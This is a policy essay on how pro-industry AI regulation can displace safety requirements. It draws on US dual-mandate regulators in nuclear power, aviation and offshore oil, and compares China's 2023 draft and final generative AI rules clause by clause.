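# When Pro-Industry AI Regulation Crowds Out Safety Requirements

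## What crowding out means and how to recognise it

Since 2023, governments in Asia, Europe and North America have written rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and most want those rules both to reduce harm from AI and to strengthen their domestic AI industries. China's measures for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) give development and security equal weight. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that sell AI and is also meant to spread its use. Britain called its 2023 plan "a pro-innovation approach".

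Promoting industry and protecting safety can coexist in one text for years, but when they conflict, safety sometimes loses. Economists use "crowding out" to describe government borrowing that displaces private investment. In AI regulation, it means that lawmakers or officials remove, narrow, delay or leave unenforced a safety requirement because they want to promote industry, and put nothing of similar effect in its place. A safety requirement is a legal duty meant to prevent harm from AI, such as a duty to test a system before selling it, assess its risks, report accidents or keep a human in charge of its decisions.

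Ordinary compromise differs from crowding out and is much more common. Lawmakers drop a form that duplicates another, or replace a vague duty with a narrower one that inspectors can check. Companies gain from such changes, and the public may lose nothing. A legislature that replaces licensing with strict inspections has compromised, but one that gives up licensing without a substitute to keep a start-up in the country has crowded out safety. Many real bargains fall somewhere between, and the judgement then depends on how much protection was lost and how far industrial policy was the reason.

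### Which harms count as safety

"Safety" covers different harms in different jurisdictions. Chinese rules put heavy weight on political content, such as text that attacks the state or its official values. The AI Act grew out of EU product safety law, which also governs toys, lifts and medical devices, but it adds fundamental rights. Its purpose clause, quoted in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), also covers democracy, the rule of law and the environment. In California, and in British debates about frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), lawmakers have worried more about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Researchers also disagree about what the word covers. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) describes a field that concentrates on harmful content,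 manipulation and threats to human survival, and argues that it should include job losses.

These differences affect what counts as a replacement of "similar effect". If a ministry abolishes a test for dangerous medical advice and introduces a filter for political content, it has not replaced the test, however strict the filter is, because the two address different harms. Old and new requirements should therefore be compared one kind of harm at a time.

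### Where a requirement can weaken

Take an invented duty: any company that offers a chatbot to the public must first pay an independent laboratory to test it for dangerous medical advice. Officials who want to lighten this duty can do so in at least six places:

- the duty itself: the company may run the test on its own, or "must test" becomes "should consider testing";
- who falls under it: the wording stays, but it now applies only to chatbots with more than ten million users;
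- the start date, which moves back by two years, perhaps more than once;
- the penalty: a share of turnover becomes a fixed sum that a large company can treat as a running cost;
- the body in charge: responsibility passes from the health regulator to the economy ministry;
- that body's staff and powers: it has four inspectors, and no right to demand documents.

Changes of the last kind do not appear in the statute. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that American regulators' budgets are a small fraction of federal spending, and infers that Congress meant its cuts to slow regulation, since they could hardly have saved much money. AI regulators have the added difficulty that private companies pay specialists more, as von Knebel observes in a policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila. A regulator without its own experts may come to depend on the companies for its knowledge.

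The 2012 political science collection *Dismantling Public Policy* distinguishes active dismantling from dismantling by default, in which a rule stays on the books while governments let it decay, and from symbolic action, in which politicians announce cuts that they barely carry out. Lenschow et al. (2020), writing on EU environmental policy, advise scholars to look for subtler shifts in implementing measures and patterns of enforcement. Both lessons apply to AI, since a law may stop working without being amended and politicians may call for deregulation without changing anything.

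### A four-step test

An accusation of crowding out needs answers to four questions:

1. What did the earlier text require?
2. What does the later text, or the regulator's practice, require?
3. What evidence ties the change to the promotion of industry?
4. What, if anything, replaced the lost duty?

The result depends on the earlier text chosen for comparison. Officials often put more into a draft than they expect to keep, so comparing against a draft can exaggerate the loss of safety requirements. A law already in force is a more reliable baseline.

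Motive is the hardest thing to establish. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that scholars and commentators regularly mistake a plausible story for proof. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission that supervised the railways could be made useful to them. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as evidence that the railways controlled their regulator, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter expected them to. A lobbying letter from an AI company likewise shows only what the company wanted. Stronger evidence includes an official explanation, a leaked negotiating paper, a clause that copies a company's proposal word for word, and a threshold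 that exempts exactly one firm, particularly if that firm is a domestic champion, a home company that the government wants to see compete with foreign leaders.

A minister's general remark about innovation is little evidence of crowding out, because such remarks are common. Birhane and colleagues read 100 news articles about AI policy, a quarter from their own collection and the rest from Reuters. They found that the most common argument in defence of industry's position was "regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16 per cent of the articles.

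Several other explanations are worth considering before concluding that a safety requirement was crowded out. Companies may have been unable to meet it, as with a rule that a chatbot must never make a mistake. The technical standards may not have been ready, since a law can require a test by a recognised method before engineers have agreed on one. Another lobby may have pressed for the change. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens. Some of these groups also buy AI and would like lighter duties for themselves. A foreign government may also have threatened tariffs on behalf of its own companies. Where a bill never appears, inertia may also be the explanation.

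Suppose a draft law on chatbots covers every company from January. The final law exempts chatbots with fewer than ten million users and starts two years later. The economy minister told parliament that the threshold will spare the country's only chatbot maker, which has six million users. The delay followed a letter from the standards body, whose engineers had not finished the test method. Meanwhile, the health ministry has ordered all chatbot companies, including small ones, to report injuries within three days.

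The threshold is a case of crowding out. The minister publicly gave the reason for it, and the injury report, though useful, cannot replace a test before launch because it comes only after someone has been harmed. On this evidence, the delay is not a case of crowding out, but it would be if the economy ministry had refused the standards body the staff to finish on time. A single verdict on the whole law would hide this difference. Users of the exempt chatbot also keep some protection if patients can already sue a chatbot maker for negligence under general law, though only after an injury.

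### Why the two aims can compete

One reason is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He thought companies want four things from the state: cash, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. One of his tests used the truck weight limits that every American state had in the early 1930s. He found stricter limits where rail journeys were short and trucks competed hardest with trains, which suggested that the railways had influenced the rules. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, a later appraisal by Carrigan and Coglianese, reports another explanation. States with long rail journeys may have had sparser populations,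 so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people on their emptier roads. In that case, the pattern would reflect legislators' concern for public safety.

In Stigler's account, the industry wants regulation because it keeps competitors out. In crowding out, the industry instead wants less regulation. Moss and Carpenter call pressure to reduce regulation "corrosive capture" and think it is now probably much more common than pressure to extend regulation. One law can show both patterns, when large companies accept a duty they already fulfil and resist any new one.

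Capture and crowding out overlap but are not the same. Carpenter and Moss define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016). Crowding out doesn't require that intent, because a government may weaken a duty unasked if it wants a national AI company. To recognise crowding out, one only has to identify a particular duty and the harm it was meant to prevent. One doesn't have to define the public interest, which the law professor Neomi Rao, a speaker on the panel that the article covered, thought very hard to do.

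The closest look at capture in AI regulation is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 17 experts from government, universities, think tanks and other non-profits in January and February 2024. Thirteen were on the American side, three were European and one was British. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, meaning large models usable for many tasks. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed a table of channels of influence and asked which ones mattered.

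Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the danger Stigler had in mind, that companies might use regulation against competitors. In 15 interviews, experts pointed to agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss. For example, companies told American officials that regulation would make the country lose a race with China. In 13 interviews, experts mentioned advocacy such as private meetings and dinners. But most of the experts did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

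The experts named 14 goals that regulation should have. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, innovation in three and competitiveness in two. Ministers would probably have ranked these differently, and so might company staff. The study is also limited because none of the three jurisdictions was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in early 2024, so the experts had little to say about enforcement and named no attempt to reshape the regulators themselves. Half of the places where a duty can weaken are in enforcement or in the regulators.

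Birhane and colleagues use newer material but a looser measure. They counted 249 instances of 27 capture tactics in their 100 articles. Before discussion, the two readers of each article agreed on every tactic in 21 articles and on no tactic in 35. The researchers state that they did not try to quantify how much capture occurs.

Even officials whom no company has approached may drift towards promotion, for a reason that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out for employees. Some duties are easy to measure and others are not. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking; a factory worker on piece rates may turn out more goods of lower quality. The mechanism fits in one line. Let a worker put effort *t*₁ into one task and *t*₂ into another, for rewards of *a*₁ and *a*₂ per unit, and let the cost of effort *C*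 depend only on the total. The worker chooses the two efforts to maximise

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

An extra hour of work is equally burdensome on either task, so if *a*₁ exceeds *a*₂, every hour goes to the better-paid task. When nobody can measure the other task, its reward is zero, and any bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from it. In the full model, which adds uncertainty, cautious workers dislike pay that depends on a noisy measure, and employers must compensate them for the risk. As a result, even a task that employers can measure, but only imprecisely, earns a weak reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract.

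Investment, jobs and new companies are easy to count and arrive within a minister's term, while accidents prevented by testing do not appear in statistics. If budgets and careers depend on what superiors can count, an agency responsible for both promotion and safety will tend to favour promotion. This reasoning draws an analogy with workers paid piece rates, but regulators are not paid that way. The tendency can also reverse after a disaster, when safety becomes the most visible issue. Some harms, such as a chatbot displaying a forbidden sentence, are visible from the start, so by this logic content rules should hold up better than duties to prevent rare catastrophes.

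Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy was to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In government, this is a reason to avoid a dual mandate, in which one body has a legal duty both to promote an industry and to police it, as the American nuclear regulator once had.

### Why they may support each other

The opposite view is that safety requirements help the market grow. A hospital cannot judge for itself whether an AI system is safe. If the law requires every seller to test, the hospital has some reason to trust what it buys, and careful companies no longer lose sales to careless ones. The AI Act rests partly on this idea. Its stated purpose is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting people from harm. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2025 British survey in which 72 per cent of respondents wanted stronger regulation to feel comfortable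 with AI. However, this is weak evidence about purchases, because people often use products they say they distrust.

Carrigan and Coglianese make a related complaint that Stigler assumed, but never showed, that the industry's interest conflicts with the public's. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the choice between digital regulation and innovation a false one. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites her argument but disagrees, arguing that laws for particular technologies entrench established companies and suppress experiments, and that the general law of contract, injury and fraud is usually enough. Anyone who accepts Dickinson's view will see less loss when a legislature drops a duty specific to AI.

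The trust argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. Buyers care about a faulty diagnosis or an unfair hiring tool because they or their customers would suffer from it. But a model that helps a stranger make a weapon may still serve its paying customers well, so the need to keep their trust gives the developer little reason to prevent that harm.

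## Regulators that had to promote and police: nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil

Nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil in the United States each had a federal agency with a dual mandate to help the industry grow and to prevent accidents such as reactor meltdowns, plane crashes and well blowouts. In each case, a scandal or disaster led politicians to change the arrangement. They blamed the dual mandate for weak oversight, though the evidence for that explanation is uneven.

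### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical data about atomic energy and made a private nuclear industry a national goal. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making weapons, encourage private nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as safety regulator, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". They were hard to separate because the engineers who understood reactors worked for the agency that developed them, but they conflicted because strict rules raised the price of plants that the agency wanted utilities to build.

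According to the NRC, a growing number of critics in the 1960s called the AEC's rules too lax on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. The hardest dispute was over emergency core cooling, the systems that flood a reactor with water if its normal coolant escapes. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe and never reached the simulated core. The AEC held public hearings on its cooling rules between January 1972 and July 1973, and some of its own scientists testified that they doubted the safety margins. The agency adopted stricter criteria in December 1973. An agency with a dual mandate could therefore tighten a safety requirement, but it took outside critics and a public record.

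By then few people defended the AEC. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate it. Supporters also wanted a single body to research every source of energy because of the 1973 oil shortage. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department, the NRC and a new energy research agency both opened on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

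Two months after the NRC opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a serious fire while using a lit candle to look for air leaks. The AEC had licensed the plant, so the fire is weak evidence of how well separating promotion from regulation worked. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is a better test. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate it, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work. Congress had removed the legal duty to promote nuclear power, but the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, its rules and the plants it had already approved.

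### Aviation

Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a similar pair of duties in 1958. The agency had to regulate air commerce for both its development and its safety, and to promote civil aeronautics, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its cargo hold contained oxygen generators, which produce intense heat when activated, and a maintenance contractor had packed them improperly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but makes no rules, blamed the contractor and the airline. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. The board had asked for them after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided that they would cost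 more than they were worth.

The FAA declined to impose this specific safety requirement, but it is less clear whether its duty to promote aviation was the reason. American agencies routinely weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, and an FAA with no promotional duty might have made the same decision.

Critics attacked the FAA's dual mandate, and Congress amended it in the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which became law that October. Under *49 U.S.C. § 40101*, the FAA administrator must now treat safety and security as "the highest priorities in air commerce". Congress also inserted "safety of" before "air commerce" in the title of a neighbouring section, *49 USC 40104*, according to notes in the U.S. Code. But that section still tells the agency to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department,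 reportedly told PBS that a footnote to the bill disclaimed any intention to change how the agency worked. The source for her remark is a pilots' forum thread, *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*, but the section's surviving wording is consistent with it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor gave a false reading. For decades the FAA had let selected employees of manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. This saved public money and gave the agency access to engineers it could not afford to hire. Congress had also urged the FAA to delegate more, partly so that American manufacturers could bring aircraft to market faster.

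In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The House transportation committee was harsher in its September 2020 report. It found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had rated the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

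By then the 1996 amendment was more than twenty years old, so changing the FAA's statement of purpose had not made it an independent regulator. The FAA depended on Boeing for knowledge, and would have under any wording. In December 2020 Congress tried to reduce that dependence by giving the FAA a say in which company employees may act on the agency's behalf and forbidding companies to interfere with their work.

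### Offshore oil

Before 1982, the Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management shared the work of leasing the seabed, supervising wells and collecting royalties. They duplicated each other's work and argued over jurisdiction, and a commission of inquiry estimated that poor royalty collection was costing the government several hundred million dollars a year. To fix these problems, Interior Secretary James Watt put offshore leasing, offshore safety and royalty collection into one new agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS).

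In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. It killed 11 people and released nearly five million barrels of oil over three months, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). President Obama appointed a commission, whose *Final Report* (2011) blamed both management failures across the drilling industry and the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", the commission wrote, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The agency also lacked technical expertise. Its funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium.

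Other investigators disagreed about how much the regulator mattered. A joint inquiry by the Coast Guard and the agency that replaced MMS mainly blamed the companies. The World Resources Institute objected in *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011). The replacement agency had an obvious interest in how much blame the regulator received, since much of its staff came from MMS.

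The dual mandate is a poor explanation for the misconduct that made MMS notorious. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relations with industry contacts. They worked mainly in a programme that took royalties in the form of oil and sold it, and had nothing to do with well safety. According to a second report, in May 2010, inspectors in the district office at Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from companies they inspected, until the practice stopped in 2007. One employee explained that nearly all of the inspectors had worked on the same platforms, and that some had known the oil workers all their lives. Hiring from a small labour market would produce such ties even in an agency that only inspected.

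The department announced within a month of the explosion that it would break up MMS. Royalty collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later the department split the rest of the agency between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leased the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspected the rigs.

### Whether the structure was to blame

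In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Berkeley law professor Eric Biber applies to whole agencies the logic of the multitask problem, in which effort goes to whatever superiors can measure. In a passage quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), he predicts that an agency will regularly do badly on a goal if progress is hard to measure and pursuing it interferes with goals that are easier to measure. Both conditions must hold, so an agency may still do well on a goal that nobody can measure if nothing competes with it. Offshore accident prevention meets both conditions, because avoided blowouts can't be counted, leases and barrels can, and a cautious inspector slows production.

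Christopher Carrigan (2012) tested the wider claim across federal agencies in *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard dissertation that he expanded into a 2017 book. He used the White House budget office's ratings of nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, taking only the score, from 0 to 100, for whether a programme achieved its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's scores, weighted by funding. He counted an agency as "multiple-purpose" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

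The 38 multiple-purpose agencies, which combined regulation with other work, averaged 47.9 points, compared with 63.3 for the 11 agencies that only regulated and 56.2 for the 95 that did not regulate. In a regression that controlled for each agency's budget and political leaning, multiple-purpose agencies scored about 9.5 points lower. The gap was almost identical when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department.

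This supports the critics of dual mandates. But if promotion drew effort away from policing, the regulatory programmes of mixed agencies should have scored worse than their other programmes, and they averaged 49.0 against 48.2. Staff confusion explained some of the gap between mixed agencies and others. In mixed agencies, 29 per cent of employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against about 32 per cent elsewhere. Allowing for this shrank the gap by only 14 per cent.

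The test has limits that matter for accident prevention. An agency that regulates and also pays for research counts as mixed, although the two tasks may not conflict. George W. Bush's budget office assigned the scores, and agencies with a conservative reputation received higher ones. As the Cato Institute observes in its review of the book, the scores also don't measure whether a rule was worth having. A rating system based on stated, checkable goals is likely to miss the neglect Biber describes, which by definition occurs where goals are hard to check. MMS had a good record on spills until its last year as regulator, and Carrigan himself warns that such a record can hide the danger of rare, extreme events.

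*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a follow-up article, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. This conflict is closer to the dual mandate, where an official may have to court a company and discipline it.

Carrigan's study of MMS casts more doubt on the critics' usual argument that an agency that depended on oil revenue would not risk reducing it. He found that the revenue collectors and the safety staff barely worked together. In 2008, 74 per cent of the agency's business staff were in Colorado and 69 per cent of its engineers and investigators were in Louisiana, and their computer systems were not fully linked. Congress did let MMS keep some income to pay for its own work, but it fixed the amount in advance, and the money came from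 rent on leases that were not yet producing oil. If this created any incentive, it was to withhold drilling permits. Congress and its auditors also complained for years about how MMS handled revenue, which would be surprising if the agency had sacrificed safety to collect money.

Carrigan takes the conflict between leasing and safety more seriously, because those staff did work side by side. Watt had put them together to end the old quarrels. But Carrigan attributes the tilt towards drilling mainly to outside pressure. In 1995 Congress cut royalties to encourage deepwater wells, before companies had the technology to drill them safely. In 2006 it ordered the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. From the mid-1990s Congress held no hearings on offshore regulation, and polls showed the public moving towards favouring production over environmental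 protection. He argues that a separate safety agency would have faced the same demands.

If this argument is right, the agency's structure deserves much less of the blame, but the promotion of industry is still at fault. If inspectors went easy on drillers because elected politicians wanted more oil, safety lost out to industrial policy, whichever agency employed them. The agency's structure may still have made that pressure more effective. According to a review by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, political demands for drilling worked largely because the people responsible for safety worked so closely with those selling leases. The size of that effect is unknown because there is no way to observe how two separate agencies would have performed in the years before 2010.

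Carrigan expected the split to bring back the coordination problems of the years before 1982, and the review describes a cycle in which governments combine agencies for efficiency, divide them after a disaster and then combine them again. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which reunites offshore leasing and safety. He kept royalty collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest, although Carrigan's evidence suggests that combining it with the other functions was less dangerous than combining leasing with safety. The order keeps existing safety regulations in force and gives duplicated management and computer systems as a reason for the merger. It also lists the administration's "energy dominance" policy among the merger's aims.

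Burgum's order attributes the 2010 disaster to the companies and not to how MMS was organised. It omits the Oil Spill Commission's finding that the agency's job of expanding drilling had compromised its work on safety. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken oversight. Less than a month after the order, the department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling. Anchondo (2026) notes in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* that this was the Trump administration's second attempt. The first was in 2020, when separate bureaus still handled leasing and safety.

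## China's 2023 generative AI rules: what changed between draft and final text

In the American cases, the regulator also had the job of helping the industry grow. China's first rules for generative AI, by contrast, came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which manages public opinion online and is the government arm of the Communist Party's propaganda apparatus (Kawashima 川島, 2025, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*). On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules under its own name alone. Comments closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved a text on 23 May. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, dated 10 July, carried the names of seven agencies and took effect on 15 August.

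The table lists the main changes. The draft's wording comes from the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and the final wording comes from AGORA's archived translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
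|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve its quality and increase the same four properties (Art. 7) |
| Banned output | Filter it, and prevent its recurrence within three months (Art. 15) | Promptly stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
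| User data | No profiling of users from what they type or how they use the service (Art. 11) | No profiling clause; no collection of unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Dependence | Prevent over-reliance and addiction among users (Art. 10) | The same, for minors only (Art. 10) |
| Identity | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such clause (Art. 9) |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | For services able to shape opinion or mobilise society (Art. 17) |
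| Disclosure | Information that could affect users' trust or choices (Art. 17) | Explanations to inspectors (Art. 19) and a general duty to increase transparency (Art. 4) |
| Research and in-house use | No exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt if the public gets no service (Art. 2) |
| Penalty where other laws set none | Up to suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Up to suspension, with no fine (Art. 21) |

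The draft never had legal force, and compared with the rules already in force, the Interim Measures mostly added duties. Since January 2023, China's regulation on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media) had required companies to label generated content and review users' prompts and the output. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) also lists security assessments for some of these services, such as those that edit faces or touch on national security.

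### Who wanted the changes

At least two speakers objected to the draft at a Renmin University conference about two weeks after its release. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, argued that guaranteeing accuracy conflicts with how generative AI works, and that early supervision should focus on illegal uses. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a research institute of the industry ministry, similarly objected to an across-the-board demand for truth. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Baidu also "quietly lobbied" for changes. The company had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft appeared.

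It is less clear what other companies wanted. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, names SenseTime, Xiaomi, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk alongside Baidu as companies whose feedback appears to have influenced the final text. It attributes no particular request to SenseTime, so any claim that the company influenced a specific clause would be a guess. Sun and Zeng's earlier article, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023), reported general doubts among industry representatives and lawyers about whether anyone could guarantee that data was true, since developers use open internet text and synthetic material. Scholars also pressed for changes, and seven jointly proposed a narrower security assessment.

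The list of signatories suggests pressure from inside the government. The CAC issued the draft alone, but it issued the final text jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The NDRC, which plans the economy, signed second, and Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as one measure of bureaucratic influence. Co-signature alone proves little, because the CAC had also issued the drafts of its two earlier AI regulations alone, and Sheehan lists other ministries among the signatories of both final versions. But the NDRC and the science ministry had signed neither, so their signatures here matter more. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) expected the science ministry to act as a counterweight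 to the CAC. Kawashima presumes, from the signatures and the softened clauses, that other departments objected strongly to the draft, but no published record shows who made which changes.

The leadership's wishes are better documented. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for developing general-purpose AI, creating an "innovation ecosystem" and guarding against risk, in that order. An official question-and-answer text, Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, gives this instruction as the first reason for the Interim Measures. Economic growth had also fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips that October. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) notes that the final text came out a day after Premier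 Li Qiang met the large internet companies and offered them support.

The final text also offers industry more support. Article 3 places "equal emphasis on development and security" and provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, graded by type of service. Article 5 encourages the use of generative AI in every industry. Article 6 promotes Chinese algorithms, chips and software, shared computing power and access to public data for training. The draft's Article 3 also supported domestic technology, but in a single sentence. These articles don't remove any safety requirements. They establish that industrial growth was an aim of the revision, which satisfies the third step of the four-step test, but only for the text as a whole. Separate evidence is needed to show that this aim explains the loss of a particular duty.

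### Duties that no developer could have met

A language model composes text by predicting what is likely to come next, and even the best models sometimes invent facts. Kawashima points out that a strict reading of the draft would therefore have kept every chatbot off the market. Developers could not have fully met the duty to ensure that training data were true either, because they collect billions of words that nobody can check one by one. That duty also conflicted with the duty to ensure diversity, since a varied collection of human writing contains errors and opinions.

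The final text replaces the draft's duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort through "effective measures", a vague phrase that could require much or little. Under the test, this is ordinary compromise, because although the promotion of industry influenced the change, the old duty could never have protected anyone in practice. Neither version included a duty to test medical answers before launch or to publish error rates, either of which would have been more useful.

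The final text kept the duty to use lawful data. According to Library of Congress' *China*, it no longer makes providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources. The wording did change, but Article 7 still requires data from lawful sources. It now also requires lawful foundation models, which adds a duty for companies that build services on someone else's model.

The three-month deadline is a mixed case. A company can filter a banned answer within days, but it cannot promise that a model will never produce anything similar again. Retraining costs money, especially when a company still supports several older models. The China Project thought this burden might result in too few open-source models. In their earlier article, Sun and Zeng explained that open-source models often pass through a chain of contributors, and many come without a full account of their training data. A small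 company at the end of the chain could not easily retrain the model or describe what went into it.

The final version replaces the draft's deadline with a duty to act "promptly" and adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. This is a reasonable substitute for the deadline, but it covers less content. The draft applied to any output that broke the rules, including false statements, whereas Article 14 applies only to illegal content. If a chatbot repeatedly gives bad advice about a medicine and the advice breaks no law, the provider no longer has a specific duty to correct it. The general duty to improve accuracy still applies, but it has no trigger or time limit. A commentary by Li, Yao and Ou (李, 姚 and 欧, 2023), *新规出台,如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善*, likens Article 14 to a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows set steps. This is an interpretation, since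 the article does not promise immunity.

### Protections that could have stayed

The ban on profiling was different, because any company could have obeyed it by not building profiles. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe profiling as labelling people by their behaviour for purposes such as precise marketing, user research and personalised services. Profiling by a chatbot is more intrusive than profiling by a shopping site, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and family quarrels.

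The final text bars the collection of unnecessary personal information, which the draft didn't mention, and the Personal Information Protection Law still applies. But a company that collects data lawfully, with consent, may now build a profile from it. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say the revised article fits better with the consent principle in the general privacy law and leaves companies more room to use what people type to improve their models. The first effect would be a legal reason for the change and the second a commercial one, and the official explanation of the Interim Measures doesn't settle which prevailed. This change is the strongest candidate for crowding out in the comparison, because the government was revising the text to favour industry and replaced a workable privacy protection with a weaker one. The case is incomplete without a document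 linking the change to the companies' wishes.

The final text also narrowed the duty to prevent over-reliance and addiction from all users to minors. The draft followed Chinese media reports of suicides abroad after conversations with chatbots, which Sun and Zeng include among the events behind it. Adults can also become dependent on chatbots, and providers could have shown them warnings or reminders to take a break. The final text's only replacement for this protection for adults is a general ban on endangering other people's physical and psychological well-being. Kawashima calls the change a slight relaxation. It is unknown whether officials relaxed the duty to help industry. They may have thought that adults could look after themselves, a common position in consumer law.

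The final text reduced disclosure to users more than disclosure to regulators. The draft required providers to supply information that could affect users' trust or choices, including descriptions of training data, annotation rules and algorithms, as the authorities required. It did not state clearly whether users would receive all of it. Under the final Article 19, providers must explain such matters to inspectors and give them technical and data support, while inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential. Sun and Zeng regard the new inspection duty as narrower in some respects and stricter in others. Kawashima considers it a relaxation because providers must explain information rather than submit it. For the public, Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures to increase transparency, but largely lets them choose what to reveal.

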